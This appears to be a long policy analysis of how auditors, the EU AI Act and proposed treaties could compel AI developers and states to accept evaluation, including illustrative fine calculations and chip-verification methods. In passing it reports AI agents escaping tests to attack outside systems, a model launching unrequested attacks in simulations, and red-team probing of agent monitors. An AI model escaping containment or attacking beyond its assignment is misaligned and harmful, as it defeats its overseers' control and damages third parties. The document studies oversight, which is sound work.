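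None of the companies had a right to approve the published text, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the exercise without METR telling the public. The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR told readers about a redaction only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

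METR said it offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relations with companies. In Stedman's terms, this is inducement. But outsiders can't learn anything from a refusal they don't know about, whereas other governments knew when Iraq refused inspectors. All four companies in METR's report finished the exercise, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began it and left. The small number of documented refusals by AI developers is therefore poor evidence that refusals are rare.

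Examples of narrowed access are easier to find. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review how it had tested the dangerous capabilities of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. METR (2025) described the scope as intentionally narrow. A recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved the text. Earlier that year METR had complained of having little time to test two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected that more effort would have revealed better performance, so its results were closer to a minimum than a measure of the models' abilities.

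The clearest reported case of developers withholding access involved Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, which had no legal power to require access. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test their newest models before release. Leading developers had backed such testing at a summit in Britain five months earlier. Meta's Nick Clegg objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country. Testers could have removed this inconvenience by sharing one set of tests. Anthropic gave the institute early access to a model that June, and OpenAI did so later in the year.

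### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies host embedded outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on how fast it develops more powerful models, and that governments cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

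An embedded evaluator would solve some of the problems that METR had in August. Someone already working in the building when an incident began would know which logs existed and could ask for them before anyone had chosen which ones to share. The company could still end the arrangement, but outsiders would probably notice.

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor would risk damaging its reputation and displeasing the president, which may matter a good deal if it does business with the government.

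Little has been published since. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's tested the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing one review in October and the other in November.

All of this is useful, but Anthropic had accepted much the same before the pledges. By March, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some of METR's own staff received a redacted version. METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. METR's list of published work up to November 5 includes no permanent placement at either company and no audit under the accord.

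Pre-release testing in Britain now goes further than it did in 2024. The Next Web reported that the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, before its release and with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In simulations, Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could not have measured this without OpenAI's help. It published the result on September 28, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, and had no power to delay the release.

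### Secrets, terms and speed

Fear of losing trade secrets is one fairly well documented motive. In August OpenAI let the investigators read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but restricted what they could publish, citing intellectual property, which is consistent with worry about competitors. The worry has some basis, because attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

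A developer with this fear resembles a limited spoiler, since auditors can address the fear by reading documents at the company's offices and leaving the details out of their reports. But secrecy doesn't explain why OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its own inquiry from the investigation, since the investigators could have examined them on the same terms. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid duplicating work, since it had hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check what the agents had done on its network. It may also have been thinking of its legal position, because several attorneys general had shown an interest in the case.

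All the companies that METR has worked with negotiated terms, but that alone doesn't make them greedy spoilers. The published terms have mostly moved in the auditors' favor. OpenAI approved the text of METR's gpt-oss review in 2025, but none of the four companies had the right to approve the industry report of early 2026. OpenAI also extended the August investigation twice, though it kept its power to redact. The auditors made concessions without much apparent pressure because they feared losing access, so nobody knows how hard these companies would bargain if an auditor refused their terms.

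None of these records shows a developer that would refuse to slow down no matter what others offered. Amodei and Altman have both said that the industry should pace itself, though saying so required little sacrifice. Axios reported that OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in August, which was a greater sacrifice. This is some evidence that OpenAI's aims are not fixed, though a two-week pause after a public embarrassment is a mild test.

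Agreeing to an audit reveals even less about this than a pause does. A company determined to build the most powerful system as fast as possible could let METR in every month, because METR cannot stop a training run and a friendly audit is good publicity. It would behave differently from other companies only if an auditor's findings could hurt it, for example by delaying a release. METR and the British institute can report that a model is dangerous, but the developer decides whether to release it.

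## The EU AI Act: compelling a developer that refuses

METR and Britain's AI Security Institute can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to order a developer to give access and to fine one that doesn't. The Commission's AI Office uses this power to supervise developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. These developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from attackers and report serious incidents.

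Even so, the Commission needs the developer's cooperation. It can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI products, such as those built by the underlying model's developer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act's articles on models don't give it these powers. The Commission can demand a model's weights but cannot seize them, so a developer that refuses keeps them secret but risks a penalty.

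### One refusal, from request to fine

If the AI Office asks a developer that sells its model in Europe for risk assessments and incident records, Article 91 of the AI Act requires the request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. The request must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no standard deadline, but two to six weeks seems likely for most requests. A developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes.

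The developer doesn't answer the AI Office's request for information, though Article 91 obliges it to. It might argue that it could ignore the request because the AI Office called its first requests to model developers "simple" ones. According to Mondaq, companies may ignore a simple request about an AI product and are bound only by one issued as a formal decision. The argument looks weak for models, because Article 91 doesn't distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions.

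If a developer refuses to hand over documents, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 of the Act allows an evaluation when the information gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. Refusing therefore helps the Commission establish the first of these grounds.

In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what the Commission can ask for, including the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do. The developer can comment on the Commission's independent experts but cannot veto them, whereas a state can turn down an inspector proposed by the IAEA. The Commission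 must consider any contract an expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months when it judges the expert's independence. This could count against METR, which knows these companies' systems better than most outsiders.

CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, objected to the draft of these rules in April, arguing that the Act makes access to a model a last resort but the draft gave the Commission unlimited access. The final version kept the long list but requires the access to suit the evaluation's objectives. The Commission sets the deadline in its decision. Because the consultation takes time, one to three months from the unanswered request to a missed deadline would be fairly quick.

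If the developer refuses again, the Commission can ask for measures under Article 93. It can require the developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so a developer that blocks the evaluation also blocks this measure. The Khmer Rouge similarly kept the UN away from the border crossings where the UN wanted to apply economic pressure. But the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and Article 93 doesn't make that depend on an evaluation. The Commission could argue that nobody should sell a powerful model that the regulator can't examine. No court has ruled on this, and judges would probably ask whether a ban was a proportionate response to missing documents.

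The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission imposes a measure. *Article 94* of the AI Act, as published by Mishcon de Reya, gives model developers the protections of an older EU law on product safety, set out in *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019). The Commission must state its exact grounds and give the developer at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent to allow that. A withdrawal could therefore follow within a month or two of the second refusal, though a cautious regulator would take longer.

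In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and evidence that appears to show a breach of the Act. CCIA Europe argued that the Act gives the Commission no such power over models, and that an implementing regulation cannot add one. The Commission kept the provision, so a developer facing an emergency ban would have an obvious ground for challenging it in court.

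The Commission can also fine the developer without working through the other steps first. *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies if the developer intentionally or negligently ignores the Commission's questions, gives misleading answers, refuses access or refuses to take the measures requested. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The draft allowed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks. The developer can see the evidence against it, though only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts. It can appeal the fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

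In theory, the Commission could fine a developer within about three months of a missed deadline, but one to two years is more realistic. The Commission opened its investigations of Google under the Digital Markets Act, another EU law, in March 2024. It fined the company a total of €890 million in July 2026, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A refusal to hand over documents should be easier to prove than Google's conduct was, but an appeal could still add years.

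### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but Mätzler is more likely to be right, since his firm represents model developers in Europe and August 29 was a Saturday.

One set of requests went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Those companies have come closest to refusing so far. In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If these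 are the same companies, the formal requests drew replies from companies that had avoided informal talks. But Arab48 describes the replies as being about safety and security, so they may have come from different companies.

The Commission's public tone hardened after the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into other organizations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, which would make it less dependent on developers' test results, but it would still have to get an unreleased model from its developer.

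In October the AI Office began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, the first test of the Act's enforcement according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 55 supports the Commission, because it also requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that arise from development. Still, the argument that the Act excludes unreleased models is probably a developer's best legal ground for refusing, because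 the main participant in the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased model.

Neither company has publicly refused. On November 6 the AI Office sent both more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that they had reported incidents as the Act requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A legal duty to answer does not help when a company has no record of what its agents did.

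The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It has announced no compulsory evaluation, withdrawal or fine under these rules, so nobody knows how it would treat a developer that refused.

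If a developer refused, the AI Office would still have other sources of evidence. It runs an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An employee could reveal that a record exists, which would make it much riskier for the developer to deny having it.

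### When a fine deters

The developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million, or about eleven days of sales. Suppose it cares only about money. Let G be what it gains by refusing, F the fine and p the chance that the Commission imposes the fine and the courts uphold it. Refusal pays if

G > p × F

If the developer thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being fined the maximum, its expected fine is €300 million, so it will refuse if it expects to gain more than that by refusing. If it puts the chance at 10 percent, the expected fine is only €60 million. These figures and the ones that follow are invented, apart from the 3 percent.

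The first case is a developer with a limited aim, which is to keep its trade secrets. It thinks there is a 5 percent chance that evaluators will leak its weights and that a leak would cost it €5 billion. Refusing saves it €250 million on average, so it will cooperate only if it thinks the chance of the maximum fine is above 42 percent (250 ÷ 600). If the evaluators work on the developer's own servers and the chance of a leak falls to 2 percent, refusing saves €100 million on average, and a 17 percent chance of the maximum fine is enough to make it cooperate.

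Better security therefore encourages a developer to cooperate, as tougher enforcement does, and offering it is how inducement is supposed to work on a limited spoiler. The Commission has partly done this. Its experts must commit to security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing anyone. CCIA Europe wanted it to verify the protocols as a strict condition of appointment, which would be a small concession if it persuaded a worried developer to cooperate.

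A greedy developer refuses whenever it expects to gain by refusing. Suppose an evaluation would delay its new model by a month, at a cost of €400 million. It will refuse unless it thinks the chance of the maximum fine is above two thirds. If no developer has ever been fined, it may guess 20 percent and refuse. If the Commission has just fined a competitor and won in court, it may guess 80 percent and cooperate. Each refusal that goes unpunished lowers everyone's estimate of the chance of a fine, so the first few refusals matter more than their size suggests.

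But the fine is capped at €600 million for this developer. If the delay lasted more than six weeks, it would cost the developer more than that, so the developer would refuse even if it were certain to be fined. The cap may turn out to be higher, because it depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. A developer whose sales doubled during the case could face a fine of €1.2 billion. The Act also doesn't make clear whether the Commission could fine a developer again for each new request it refused.

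A greedy developer would also be unlikely to refuse outright. It would probably answer late and leave things out, as most inside spoilers do. Incomplete answers carry the same maximum fine as no answer, but the Commission has to know what is missing before it can punish the omission.

The calculation breaks down for a developer with total aims, which believes that the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system will win everything. Let V be the value it puts on winning and d the amount by which refusing raises its chance of winning. It will refuse if

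d × V > p × F

If the developer values winning (V) at €10 trillion, and refusing raises its chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point, refusal is worth €10 billion to it, almost 17 times the maximum fine. A higher legal maximum would help up to a point, but the fine needed to deter the developer rises with V. If V has no limit, because the developer would not trade victory for any sum of money, no finite fine is large enough. Even if V is finite, a company can't lose more than it owns. The developer may also expect that nobody will be able to collect the fine once it has won.

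If evaluators would neither slow the developer down nor leak any of its secrets, d is zero and the developer will admit them, just as it would agree to a friendly audit. It would refuse when the evaluation threatened its lead, which is when the Commission would most want to see the model.

The chance of a fine also depends on politics. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings could raise tensions with the United States. Washington cannot veto a Commission decision the way Russia vetoed resolutions on Syria, but it can threaten tariffs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement, which suggests that the groups weren't taking enforcement for granted. A developer that expects its government to protect it will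 estimate a lower p than the law alone would justify.

### Why a market ban is different

A developer pays a fine once, but its losses from a ban grow each month until it gives way. If it earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, a ban costs it about €417 million in sales a month, which exceeds the maximum fine after about six weeks. The loss of profit would be smaller, because the developer would no longer have to run its model for European customers and could sell the spare computing capacity elsewhere if computing power is scarce. Even if it recovered half of the lost income, the ban would cost more than the fine after three months.

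This makes a ban much better suited to a greedy developer, which can't treat the penalty as a known price and pay it. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-time fine, and that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. A ban can even affect a developer with total aims, because it takes away money for chips and staff and gives its European customers to competitors, though it doesn't change what the developer wants. If the developer needs that money to win, it has a reason to cooperate regardless of how it values a fine.

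The Commission would need to enforce the ban, however. Formally, it asks the developer to withdraw the model, and the penalty for ignoring the request is another fine under the same cap. In practice, European businesses would be reluctant to build on a model under such an order, and most developers with offices and contracts in Europe would obey it.

Some developers could afford to leave the EU market. The Act's duties apply to models on that market, so a company that stops selling there escapes future requests, much as a state that quits the Non-Proliferation Treaty escapes future inspections. The company remains liable for what it did before leaving. The Commission has five years to fine it, and that period restarts with each new step in the investigation, up to a normal limit of ten years. But a company with no assets in Europe might not pay.

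Leaving the EU market makes sense for a company that sells little there or has investors or a government willing to cover the loss. Meta partly did this in July 2024, when it withheld new image-capable models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. It lost little, since it was giving the models away. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use can also leave at little loss, because it has no sales to lose. And a developer that expects to win everything within two years would give up only two years of European income, which may be less than it would lose by being evaluated.

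A ban also doesn't stop the developer from training the model and using it in California, and agents that escape from a test there can still attack a company in Paris. Constraining such a developer would require slowing the training, for example by denying the developer chips.

### What American states require

American state laws mostly require developers to publish information, not to admit outside inspectors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The report must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but developers don't have to use any. The attorney general can seek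 up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than half an hour's revenue for the developer with €20 billion in turnover.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows much the same approach. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires a developer to open its model to an inspector, so a company could refuse every outside evaluator without breaking either law. Both laws do penalize developers for failing to disclose required information or making false statements about it.

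Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits. A developer there would break the law by keeping auditors out, and the state would not have to show that the developer's model was dangerous. How much an audit reveals will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. If the developer does, it can look for a lenient one, and an auditor who wants to be hired again will have the same worry that METR's investigators admitted to at OpenAI.

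Two California bills deal with that side of the problem. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. A developer that refused would miss out only on the certificate and any advantages that came with it, which in the original bill included a defense against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not require developers to hire an auditor, so it would be more useful in a state that required audits, as Illinois does.

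## A draft treaty on superintelligence: inspecting states that own the chips and the data

European regulators can fine a company that refuses an evaluation, but nobody can fine the United States or China. If governments agreed to limit AI, each would want to inspect the others, but the inspected government would control the border, the data centers and the people who run them.

Some of the most detailed proposals for this situation come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four other MIRI researchers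 (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), rewrites the treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China and explains how governments might carry it out.

Neither text is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and both drafts describe their numbers as guesses. But the drafters have thought harder than most about a party that has unlimited goals and refuses inspection, because they believe a single state or company could end the human race by building superintelligence. Readers who doubt that will find much of the treaty excessive.

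### Declared chips and capped training

The drafts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the drafts use. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster on its territory with more capacity than 16 of these chips, bring it under monitoring at a declared site, and submit a list of locations and serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Governments would have to update the list every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

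The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 total operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval. Models that existed before the treaty could have only 10^23 operations of further training. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training one.

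At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, meter the power and rerun samples of the declared work on other machines. If they still couldn't tell whether the chips were doing banned training, the owner would have to switch them off. This gives an honest owner a strong reason to keep good records. In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors' doubts about unaccounted-for weapons were left unresolved.

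The drafts treat every unauthorized run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. They therefore skip what Stedman considered the custodian's hardest task, judging a spoiler's aims. This makes sense if the drafters are right about the danger, since a careless company and a fanatical one could produce the same machine. But a custodian that doesn't ask what a refuser wants may miss an easy solution. An army that only wants to keep strangers out of its data center has a limited aim, and Scher and colleagues do accommodate it by letting inspectors rely more on automated checks at sensitive sites.

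### Who can order an inspection

Both drafts borrow the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the version published with the book, a 15-member council would decide whether to inspect a suspected site, and eight votes would be enough to approve an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto.

The draft treaty is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention in one respect. An inspection under the Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, while the draft requires a majority to vote in favor, so members who would rather not take sides can block an inspection by abstaining. The draft is much stricter once an inspection is approved. The suspected state would have 24 hours to open the site, compared with up to 108 hours after the inspectors' arrival under the Convention, and officials could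 search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime.

A reluctant state could still obstruct inspections. The inspection team would need its approval, and Syria and Iran both kept out experts who knew their programs well. The draft calls for lists of approved inspectors, which would reduce the problem if the state had to agree to them long before any dispute. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, although the council could raise the limit.

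Scher and colleagues changed the voting. Their council starts with two members, the United States and China, and needs both to agree, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. In exchange, each would run its own verification effort with full access to the coalition's information. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, in writing, any training run above 10^22 operations. Neither country could force the other to accept an inspection, but it could retaliate against a refusal by withholding its signature and holding up the other's training. Everyone else would be subject to inspections that they couldn't veto.

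The Uppsala University researchers who compared 33 treaties proposed automatic triggers, which would remove the vote. An unexplained gap in the list of chips would be an obvious trigger. Goldschmidt hoped that the great powers would accept a rule before they knew whom it would affect. That is less likely to happen here, because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI chips and would know that the rule was aimed at them.

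### What a refuser could do unseen

How much a refuser could do in secret depends mostly on how many chips it has hidden. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform 16 × 990 trillion operations a second, or about 1.58 × 10^16. To reach the treaty's limit, they would need

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

which is about two years. A thousand chips would need 12 days. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes. It also gives the time to reach 10^26 operations, the level above which California's SB 53 classes a model as a frontier model. The power figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts each, and leave out cooling and other equipment.

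| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | 32 years | May be quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

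Real training runs seldom use chips at full speed. Scher and colleagues assume that the 16 chips run at half capacity but use less precise arithmetic that doubles their speed, so they get the same two years.

A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit several times between two updates of the official list. A cluster of 10,000 could break it once in slightly more than the 24 hours a government would get to open a suspected site. Breaking the limit would not in itself be a catastrophe, since MIRI's researchers deliberately set it below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. The greater worry is a refuser that keeps thousands of chips running for months. If models became dangerous at 10^26 operations, inspectors would have more than three years to find a cluster of 1,000 chips, but less than four months to find one of 10,000.

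The list of chips would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Before the strikes of June 2025, inspectors in Iran had verified about 98 percent of the uranium enriched to 60 percent and estimated the rest from the plants' records. With the same accuracy in a country with a million H100s, inspectors would have to take the owner's word for about 18,000 chips. Those chips could perform more than 10^26 operations in a little over two months.

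A refuser could also split its chips among many sites. A hundred groups of 16 would each be legal, and if they could work as one machine they would reach the limit in about a week. Slow connections between the sites would make the training less efficient, so it would take longer than that. The treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster, so linking the groups would break it, but no single site would look suspicious. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected better distributed training methods to make this problem worse, and thought inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

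Better algorithms would let every hidden chip do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for two years, about 1,100 chips could do what 10,000 do now. Some advances come in jumps, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold by itself. Both drafts therefore restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. That restriction is much harder to check than a chip limit, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it.

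### Finding chips that nobody declared

Some detection methods work without the refusing state's consent. Satellites can detect large data centers, their waste heat and the transmission lines that feed them, and Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably already find sites with about 10,000 H100s. Below that size, detection quickly gets harder. A thousand chips use about as much power as a thousand American homes, and a factory could easily use that much. Aluminum smelters use as much power as some of the largest data centers, so inspectors would need access to a smelter to check that it was still making aluminum.

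Outsiders can also trace chips through the sellers, since Nvidia and the companies that assemble its chips into servers know who bought them, and their governments can demand the records without asking the buyer. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory as the more reliable method, because few companies make them and a data center can be almost anywhere. Tracking could begin today, but it would miss chips that have already disappeared. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even if the number is only 100,000, a government that gathered 10,000 of them in one place could pass the treaty's limit in 28 hours.

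People can reveal violations that satellites miss. A secret data center needs electricians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them might talk. The drafts would void contracts that forbid staff to report violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. None of this requires the refusing party's consent, though that party can frighten people into silence. The custodian must also be willing to believe unwelcome testimony, such as Hussein Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

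The more precise methods need the owner's cooperation. If the owner lets them in, inspectors can already count chips and install cameras with existing technology. They could also make large training runs inefficient by keeping the fast connections within each group of, say, 128 chips and restricting the links between groups. Chips constantly exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but a finished model answering questions sends out little more than text, so each group could still serve users. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology and would not require anyone to see the owner's code.

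Several servers at known places could also locate a chip by sending it a message and timing its reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometers away. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could send replies from one place while the chip worked in another. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal versions of such hardware would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress.

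### Six layers, most of them behind the door

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, combines many of these methods into six layers. Three depend on equipment. Security features inside the chips would record what each chip had run, devices on the cables between chips would compare the traffic with the work the owner had declared, and sensors would measure power use to check that the declared work accounted for all of it. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could verify compliance alone if governments built it fully, and using several would protect against the failure of any one.

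Inspectors would have to establish that the owner's declarations were accurate, that the declared work was allowed, that no declared data center was doing undeclared work, and that no undeclared data center existed. A cheating state would look for the weakest of these checks, so the system would be roughly as strong as that check. The equipment also depends on unsolved research problems, and until they are solved, a determined state could probably get around it. Baker and colleagues think the layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

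A refusal would remove most of this protection. The equipment requires access to the chips and interviews require access to the staff, so only intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would remain. If, for illustration, each layer had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation, all six together would miss it less than 2 percent of the time, while the remaining two would miss it 25 percent of the time. The real layers would not be independent, because a government that is good at keeping secrets from spies is probably also good at silencing its staff.

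The six layers also cover only operations that use thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues chose this threshold partly to keep inspectors away from small computers, and it is sensible for rules on the largest models. It doesn't fit MIRI's treaty, which requires governments to declare clusters as small as 17 chips and sets a training limit that 1,000 chips could pass in under two weeks.

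*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School, assumes that states would invest heavily in cheating. It still concludes that outsiders could verify several kinds of AI agreement, some with existing technology and others after more research and construction. But like the RAND paper, it is mainly about catching a party that pretends to comply, which is a different problem from dealing with one that openly refuses.

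Baker and colleagues mention the option of presuming that a party that won't cooperate has broken the rules. That is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but a refusal is weak evidence of a violation. In the invented example of a state with a 20 percent chance of hiding something, one refusal raised the chance to only 43 percent, so the presumption would be wrong more often than right. It would be a fair basis for cutting off chip deliveries, which a custodian can resume the next day, but a poor one for anything irreversible.

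### Locks or inspectors

Some safeguards would restrict the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, and licenses that several countries would have to keep renewing for a chip to keep working. Their draft requires neither, although it lists remote deactivation among the possible ways to verify how owners use their chips. These safeguards are attractive because they could still work after inspectors left. North Korea cut the seals at Yongbyon, but cutting a seal would not restart a chip whose license had expired.

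Built-in restrictions could nevertheless give a defector a larger lead than inspections would. Suppose one country cheats and the others find out after two months. If the treaty relies on inspectors, the chips of the countries that comply can still do large training runs. Those countries might need a month to start training again, which would put the cheat three months ahead. If every chip instead had a permanent limit on training, and the cheat had found a way around it, the others might need 18 months to replace their chips, which would put the cheat 20 months ahead. A greedy government would therefore gain more by cheating under the permanent limit. These durations are invented, and a limit that several countries could jointly remove would shorten the lead.

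The argument assumes that the right response to a member that cheats is to race it. MIRI's researchers think such a race would probably kill everyone, so they take little comfort in a treaty that lets all its members resume AI development quickly. They worry about "breakout time", the interval between a decision to build superintelligence and success. They estimate that shutting down the existing chips and the factories that make them might lengthen it to a decade or more. They decided against this because they expect monitoring to work and don't want to lose the benefits of current AI.

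The better choice probably depends on what the likely cheat wants. The prospect of only a small lead would deter a government that wants an advantage over its rivals, but not one that expects any lead to win it everything. Probably only a shortage of chips would slow the second government down.

### Weights, data and algorithms

Inspectors concentrate on chips because chips are expensive, hard to make and physically in one place. None of this is true of a model's weights after training. A trillion weights at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive that a person can carry in a pocket. Copying them leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not show that a copy was made. An inspector who watches an official erase one copy learns nothing about any others. If the records at a uranium store have a gap, inspectors can weigh the uranium again, but they have no equivalent test for a model's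 weights.

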